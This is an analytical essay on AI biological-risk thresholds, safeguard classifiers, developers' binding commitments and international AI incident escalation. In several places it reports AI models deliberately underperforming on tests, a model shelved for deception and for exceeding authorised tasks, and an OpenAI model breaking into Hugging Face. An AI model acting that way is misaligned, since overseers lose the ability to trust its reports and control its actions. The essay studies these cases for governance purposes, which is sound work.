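The experiment behind the forecasts is the best direct evidence so far on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants got no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

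Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, against five of the 76 without it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group did better, however, on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled the chance of success.

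Only nine people completed the main tasks, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect but not against a doubling. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had. That would be expensive but possible. Atrocity forecasters can't enlarge their sample in the same way, because there are only so many countries.

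Like the forecasters, though, the researchers are always studying something out of date. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the results came out the following February, developers had released newer models.

### Testing the model itself

The main reason to expect AI thresholds to work better than atrocity warnings is that AI developers can run experiments. A forecaster can only observe a country such as Ethiopia, but a developer can give a model the same task hundreds of times, change the conditions and compare the results with an older model's. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers can compare a new model with one they already consider safe, test for a skill that attackers usually lack, or simulate much of an attack from start to finish.

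Testing is most convincing when the test is almost the same as the dangerous act. GPT-6 Astra carried out real attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system, so nobody had to infer that ability from its answers to test questions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is telling the software's maintainers about two of the previously unknown flaws Astra used, so the maintainers can check that the flaws are real.

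Biological tests are much further from the danger, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, hands-on skill and time. According to METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, yet the novices who had AI that summer did no better on the main tasks. The gap is just as clear when the test is of people using AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

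Scores also fall when a test becomes more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026), which replaced an older biology test, used open questions and tasks that required models to find information or work with files. Models' accuracy dropped by 26% to 46%.

Several problems can make a test misleading even about the model:

- **Weak elicitation.** Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds instead of carrying out long searches. It then scored below the older o3 on some questions. An official who saw only those scores would have thought the new model less capable.
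- **Saturation.** Once nearly every model gets top marks, a test can't distinguish between them. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but only 39% on a version built from flaws found in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A saturated test has the same weakness as an atrocity indicator that nearly every country meets.
- **Models that recognise a test.** A model could behave differently when it detects that people are testing it. Astra has already shown that it can do badly on purpose when told to.

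Deliberately low scores are the most serious of these problems for biology tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, treat a low score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a high score as ambiguous. In the terms used for atrocity warnings, they expect few misses and many false alarms. If models can fail on purpose, there will be more misses.

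### Two precautionary decisions

In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had to act on ambiguous test results. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give that much help. But the model was clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

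Part of the evidence came from exercises in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some without (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025). Anthropic's expert testers reported substantially greater risk in parts of the process, but the company, quoted in The Stack, said its models also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

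The results were hard for outsiders to interpret. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic set one threshold at five times the score of people using only the internet, who averaged 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. A developer that compares each model only with the last one could miss this gradual change.

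In OpenAI's own test, the agent had little effect on novices' scores. People without a biology background answered two sets of questions about making biological weapons, one with the agent and one without. With the agent, they averaged 51% instead of 45% on one set and 37% instead of 38% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest one. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing the agent without strong safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible".

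### What the safeguards cost users

Both companies added programs that check conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic wrote that some false alarms were inevitable, but expected them to affect only a narrow range of uses. It also expected the checks to need only moderate extra computing. It exempted some customers from the checks after vetting them.

OpenAI published more detailed figures for a system of two programs. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second checks whether the answer is dangerous. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second program caught 84% of the dangerous answers, and 35% of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

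Precision would probably be far lower in ordinary use, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the program catches 84% of these but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 120 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Atrocity watchlists have the same base-rate problem, which is why they include many countries where no killing follows.

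Some of the people affected would be doing valuable work. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed practical help on "dual-use" topics, which can include research on vaccines and medicines, though it planned to give vetted researchers more access. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but raises the question of how qualified researchers will get that access. Vetting may take longer for a scientist at a small laboratory than for an equally careful one at a large institute.

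### Were these false alarms?

The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that leading models from mid-2025 did not greatly help novices with laboratory work, even without safety classifiers. If the test is whether those models had clearly crossed the threshold, both decisions look like false alarms.

But the trial covered only part of what Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about. It provided a laboratory and materials, and did not examine how AI might help someone acquire them or use a weapon. It also lasted only eight weeks, while experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought the real danger was a resourceful novice willing to persist. They found that the agent's mistakes could set back someone with moderate experience by months.

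Later evidence is more worrying. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites research finding that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This shows that preparing early was sensible, though not that the models of 2025 were dangerous. Anthropic wanted time to test and improve its protections before it needed them, and could remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

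Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards anyway. They were right about Anthropic, because a false alarm that adds some filters does much less harm than one that starts a war. It's hard to judge these decisions by what happened afterwards, because if nobody uses the models in an attack, the safeguards may have worked or there may have been no danger.

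### A cheap safeguard and a halted release

The break-even rule for atrocity prevention also applies to AI. A safeguard is worthwhile if the yearly risk that a model leads to a disaster is above *p*\* = *C*/(*eL*), the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it would avert. All the costs and effects in the table are invented. The first row assumes a loss of $1 trillion, one of the cut-offs that Parry and colleagues used to define a large outbreak.

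| | Filters costing $100 million a year | Year-long halt costing $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even risk if they avert 50% and 80% of the harm | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| The same, if rival models reduce both effects to a tenth | 0.2% | 25% |
| Original effects, but a loss of $100 trillion | 0.0002% | 0.025% |

The experts put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained the abilities described, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. If one model caused all of that increase, the filters would be worthwhile in every row, but the halt would be worthwhile only if the loss were $100 trillion. If the filters were already in place, a halt would avert only another 30% of the harm for another $19.9 billion, so with a $1 trillion loss it would be worthwhile only if the risk were at least about 6.6%.

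The decision to add filters therefore doesn't require a well-calibrated estimate. Parry and colleagues' forecasters disagreed enormously about the risk of a human-caused outbreak from any source. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely to be right would use their average, about 0.5%, which is 25 times the filters' break-even risk in the first row. (The AI share of that risk would be smaller, but it could be a great deal smaller and the filters would still be worthwhile.)

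Whether a long halt is justified, however, depends on which plausible estimates are used. Before deciding on one, a developer could pause briefly to run better tests, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra. At the rate assumed here, a two-week pause would cost about $0.8 billion. Being unable to rule out a danger is a good enough reason to use filters and often to pause briefly, but it is a poor reason to stop for a year unless the possible loss is enormous.

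### The case that thresholds are too cautious

Critics can point out that developers have repeatedly treated knowledge as the ability to make a weapon. Some sceptics stress physical skills that people learn only by practice, and others stress how hard it is to get access to a suitable laboratory. Neither obstacle disappears when a model answers more questions correctly. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests don't fully address these objections, but think the importance of physical skills may be overstated, since experts also worry about other obstacles.

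Every new model can also end up triggering a "cannot rule out" threshold. Models already score near the maximum on many of the tests, and showing that a model can't do something is much harder than showing that it can. If developers treat every new model as dangerous, the threshold no longer helps them decide where to concentrate their efforts, just as a list of all 168 countries would not help a foreign ministry. They could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which result would let them remove a safeguard. A reasonable choice would be a large trial of current models that found no useful effect.

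### The case that thresholds are too lax

Concentrating on novices may mean noticing the danger too late, because AI could give experts dangerous help first. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports full agreement only that it is important to measure how much AI helps people with little skill. But the experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. OpenAI treated help for experts as a separate danger and added safeguards against it, even though its High threshold concerned novices. Help for experts is not necessarily the larger risk, because there are far fewer of them than novices and they can do more without AI.

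Automation may also weaken the argument about hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models matched or exceeded experts at tasks combining biology and software. In one laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot that assembled DNA. Assembling DNA is far from making a weapon, but a beginner with access to such a robot would need less manual skill than the participants in the 2025 trial.

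Developers' incentives are a further reason to suspect that thresholds are too high. A developer pays for its false alarms, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss. If a developer counted only 1% of a $1 trillion loss as its own, its break-even risk for the filters would rise from 0.02% to 2%. That is above the experts' 1.2-point increase, so the developer would not consider even cheap filters worthwhile. Legal liability and damage to its reputation would make it count more of the loss, but probably not all of it.

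Caution also varies between developers. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risks. Of the seven companies the Future of Life Institute compared, only Anthropic was listed as having run a trial that measured how much its model helped people. If attackers can switch to a model that nobody has tested, a careful developer's safeguards prevent less harm, and making that developer's threshold stricter will not solve the problem.

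## Should an AI threshold bind its developer?

Developers have a reason to explain alarms away, because they bear the consequences of a false alarm while other people suffer most of the harm from a miss. A binding trigger is meant to prevent this. The developer says in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level, and must do it whatever its managers think by then. If the threshold is discretionary, the same result only requires the managers to reconsider what to do.

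Most frameworks have included some binding promises. Of the 12 that METR compared in December 2025, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Two months later Anthropic, the first company to publish such a framework, withdrew its most demanding promises.

### What the first promises achieved

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments that required the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic thinks this worked for the first level that mattered. To meet its standard on chemical and biological weapons, it had to build better programs for screening conversations, and it had the safeguards running by May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

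Staff working on a safeguard have more influence if a launch depends on it. Rivals and governments can also plan around a rule more easily than around a manager's future judgement. But we can't tell how much Anthropic would have done without the rule, and it met this standard at a reasonable cost. The episode doesn't show that a developer would keep a promise if doing so cost billions.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

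Some early thresholds were crude. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It also dropped a rule requiring full tests every three months, because teams were running frequent tests instead of improving them.

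By February 2026 Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and its uncertainty gave them little reason to.

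The higher levels also required things that no company could do alone. One was security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, which the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". Anthropic separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, rather than redefining these levels to make them easy to meet.

The other reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI has to say publicly that it is doing so.

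In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats the change as a matter of trust. He objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But that exception weakens the promise most in a race, when people would most want the company to keep it.

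*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The preference for honesty seems right, because people who rely on an empty promise may not take their own precautions.

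The argument about rivals is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If one company's chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, an attacker can try another company's. But if a misaligned model is sabotaging safety tests inside Anthropic, only Anthropic can catch it, and it has reason to look however careless its rivals are. A developer could therefore commit unconditionally to monitoring its own models, and let only long halts depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's current policy is close to this, though it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

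Critics have a better complaint about the timing of some revisions. Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard in May 2025, and in the same month changed the standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. It redefined its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, five weeks before publishing a risk report that found the threshold unmet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also points out the changed definitions.

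Anthropic gave sensible reasons for the changes. It thought few employees were capable of stealing a model, and the July change kept the research threshold focused on accelerating progress. But a company that edits a threshold as its models get close will look as if it is avoiding the threshold, even when it isn't. For a year after each change, the company could report whether its models had crossed the threshold under the old wording as well as the new.

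### When discretion is worth having

A binding rule and a discretionary one lead to different results only when the alarm goes off and the developer would prefer to ignore it. Let *r* be the average risk of disaster in those cases. By the break-even rule, binding is better if

*r* > *C* / (*eL*).

With the invented costs used earlier and a loss of $1 trillion, filters break even at a risk of 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Letting managers decide whether to apply filters after an alarm is therefore worthwhile only if the alarms they ignore carry an average risk below that level. Nobody can judge risks that finely, especially not someone who wants the launch to go ahead, so an alarm should trigger filters automatically.

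A year-long halt breaks even at a risk of 2.5%, or 25% if rival models reduce its effect to a tenth. On these figures, managers who ignored alarms with an average risk of 1% would be right not to halt, and a rule forcing them to halt would do more harm than good. An automatic halt is justified only if the possible loss is far larger than $1 trillion or managers would ignore much more serious alarms than these.

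### Four decisions in 2026

| Month | Indicator | Who decided | What changed | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Criteria not public | US Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew two models until 1 July | The withdrawal and its basis in export controls |
| August | Research speed-up just under two | Anthropic | No threshold met | A risk report with redactions |
| September | Alignment tests | OpenAI | It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A brief explanation and press reports |
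| November | Expected progress | Anthropic | Research threshold met | A statement in a filing for investors |

Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

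METR read the confidential version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. The public sentence was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to its threshold.

A binding trigger set at two would have made the missing 0.03 decisive, although nobody can measure progress that precisely. In METR's main analysis that autumn, Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

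A developer could allow for this uncertainty by tying the trigger to a probability. If METR's interval is a 95% interval and the uncertainty above its estimate is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was two or more. If Anthropic had promised to act once that chance reached 10%, an estimate of about 1.55 would have been enough, given the same uncertainty, and the August estimate would have triggered action.

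A doubling is also a late signal. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally triple every year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold (81 / 3), which is three years' normal improvement in one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to triple the rate of discovery. Research takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work about nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff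 put the figure at about 12.

The model is very simple and the polls are weak evidence, but both suggest that AI will have transformed work inside a company well before the company's overall progress doubles. An alarm based on researchers' speed would go off sooner, but that speed would be harder to measure.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on the 5th. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that the company had already crossed it. On the 10th, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this decision on expected progress. Outside scrutiny may have hastened the decision, but the company was evidently close to making it before METR published. Anthropic also had another reason to be frank, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus.

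The practical effect of the announcement is unclear. Zinner points out that Anthropic could meet the threshold based on expected progress even if its newest model fell short. The policy automatically requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports that cover a model past the threshold, so the announcement may not yet trigger a review. Anthropic chose to pause general releases on 30 November, which the policy did not automatically require. Pausing releases does little by itself to address automated research, which happens inside the company.

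In September 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The decision did not depend on a published capability threshold. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

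None of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework measures deception. A company that acted only on those thresholds might have released the model, so this is good evidence for leaving managers some discretion. But if the alignment standard stays private, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passed the tests its predecessor failed.

The US government made the June decision. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*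 (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

Anthropic couldn't overrule the Commerce Department, and the department had no sales to lose. That addresses the developer's conflict of interest, but officials can have political motives. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Without that information, companies can't prepare for the threshold, and the public can't tell whether a withdrawal is well founded or arbitrary.

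### Measuring, judging and paying

Analysts who warned about El Fasher had to persuade Britain's foreign ministry to act, and Britain could only put pressure on the people arming the killers. OpenAI could make the decision itself and stop its own work directly. In August, it paused some work on GPT-6 Astra a day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical ability.

But an AI company also earns money from the systems it is judging. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's first share prospectus, shows Anthropic's conflict of interest especially clearly. On this reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Its research threshold therefore partly measures commercial success.

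This means managers may want to avoid the restrictions that come with the threshold, but a company selling shares may also like to announce that its research is accelerating. In November, admitting that it had met the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. If the same finding had meant a year's halt, the motive to find 1.97 instead of two would have been far stronger. Making the response binding therefore gives the developer more to lose from honest measurement, so a stricter rule may produce less reliable findings unless someone else does the measuring.

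### Smaller steps and outside reviewers

One remedy is to divide the response into steps, so that no single finding costs the developer too much. Anthropic's policy already suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding protections, may be sensible. For example, an estimated speed-up of 1.5 could require detailed logs of all research done by AI, and a speed-up of two could require an outside review. A long halt could come later and depend on an outside body's judgement. Managers would then have less to gain by disputing any one step, though they could still resist the last and most expensive one.

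Outside reviewers have become better informed during 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it.

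*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the confidential text of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR's study of research speed drew on much more evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff saw internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR's staff kept control of their conclusions.

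The public still can't check most of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, because evidence that a method speeds up research may also show rivals how to copy it, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead.

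Someone with legal authority could read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Reviewers can be wrong, which is a reason to use more than one group. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic selects the reviewers for the reviews its policy requires, though since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve them and has been able to demand a review.

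A company should also have to respond to its reviewers' findings. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their disagreements but sets no deadline for a reply. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded on social media to METR's November findings. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of them and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Nobody had required him to respond or to address particular criticisms.

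A duty to answer would resemble the "duty to consider" that Kate Ferguson wants for British ministers. Within 15 days, say, the company would have to state whether it accepted each finding, who had decided, and what evidence would change their minds. METR's criticisms in May would then have led to a written reply well before the August report. Managers could still give an evasive answer, but journalists, staff and the next reviewer could hold them to it. The duty would be such a small burden that there is hardly any reason to make it voluntary.

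### Escalating incidents internationally

Other countries may also need to know when something has gone wrong. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether existing law excludes the case, as it may for military uses. Three kinds of incident then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet been hurt: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of the developer's control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

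For other incidents, the assessor groups those with a common cause and considers the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it is reversible, and whether the incident was a near miss. The assessor then decides whether to escalate the case, issue an alert, or discard the case.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude for espionage, and two led to alerts. They discarded the other three. One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was the allegation that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities to violent conversations by a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this case because AI did not cause the attack, although failing to act on a warning is the kind of failure that escalation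 rules should prevent.

The test provides little evidence about false alarms because it included no sample of ordinary, harmless incidents. Its results also depend heavily on the assessors' judgement. An incident must reach level 4 on a five-point scale to be escalated for severity. Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users were both escalated this way, although neither exceeded level 3 in any single category according to the scale's numerical descriptions. Gomez and colleagues had to judge that the harms were worse in combination, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

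Their criticism of existing law is more convincing. They find that Californian and European incident-reporting rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The "manifestly failing" test for atrocities has the same weakness, because governments can rarely meet it before people have died.

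Some harms never occur as a distinct incident. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Developers would escalate every week if any sign of harm were enough, and never if they waited for a distinct incident. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend escalating when the rate changes abnormally. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean over 200,000 more people. CrisisWatch's arrows work similarly, as does Anthropic's research threshold, which compares the pace of progress with an earlier baseline. This method would first require developers to agree on definitions and collect data continuously.

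Under these criteria, the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model would probably have counted as a loss of control and led to immediate escalation. The research speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated would not have led to escalation, because no incident had occurred. The proposal therefore supplements capability thresholds but can't replace them.

An AI threshold also relies on developers to report what they see. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are almost the only people who can see the early signs of most incidents, and that they have the least incentive to report them. They argue that reporting should be mandatory. Governments would still need to agree on who receives the reports and how soon that body must reply, because classifying an incident as "escalate" does not oblige anyone to act.
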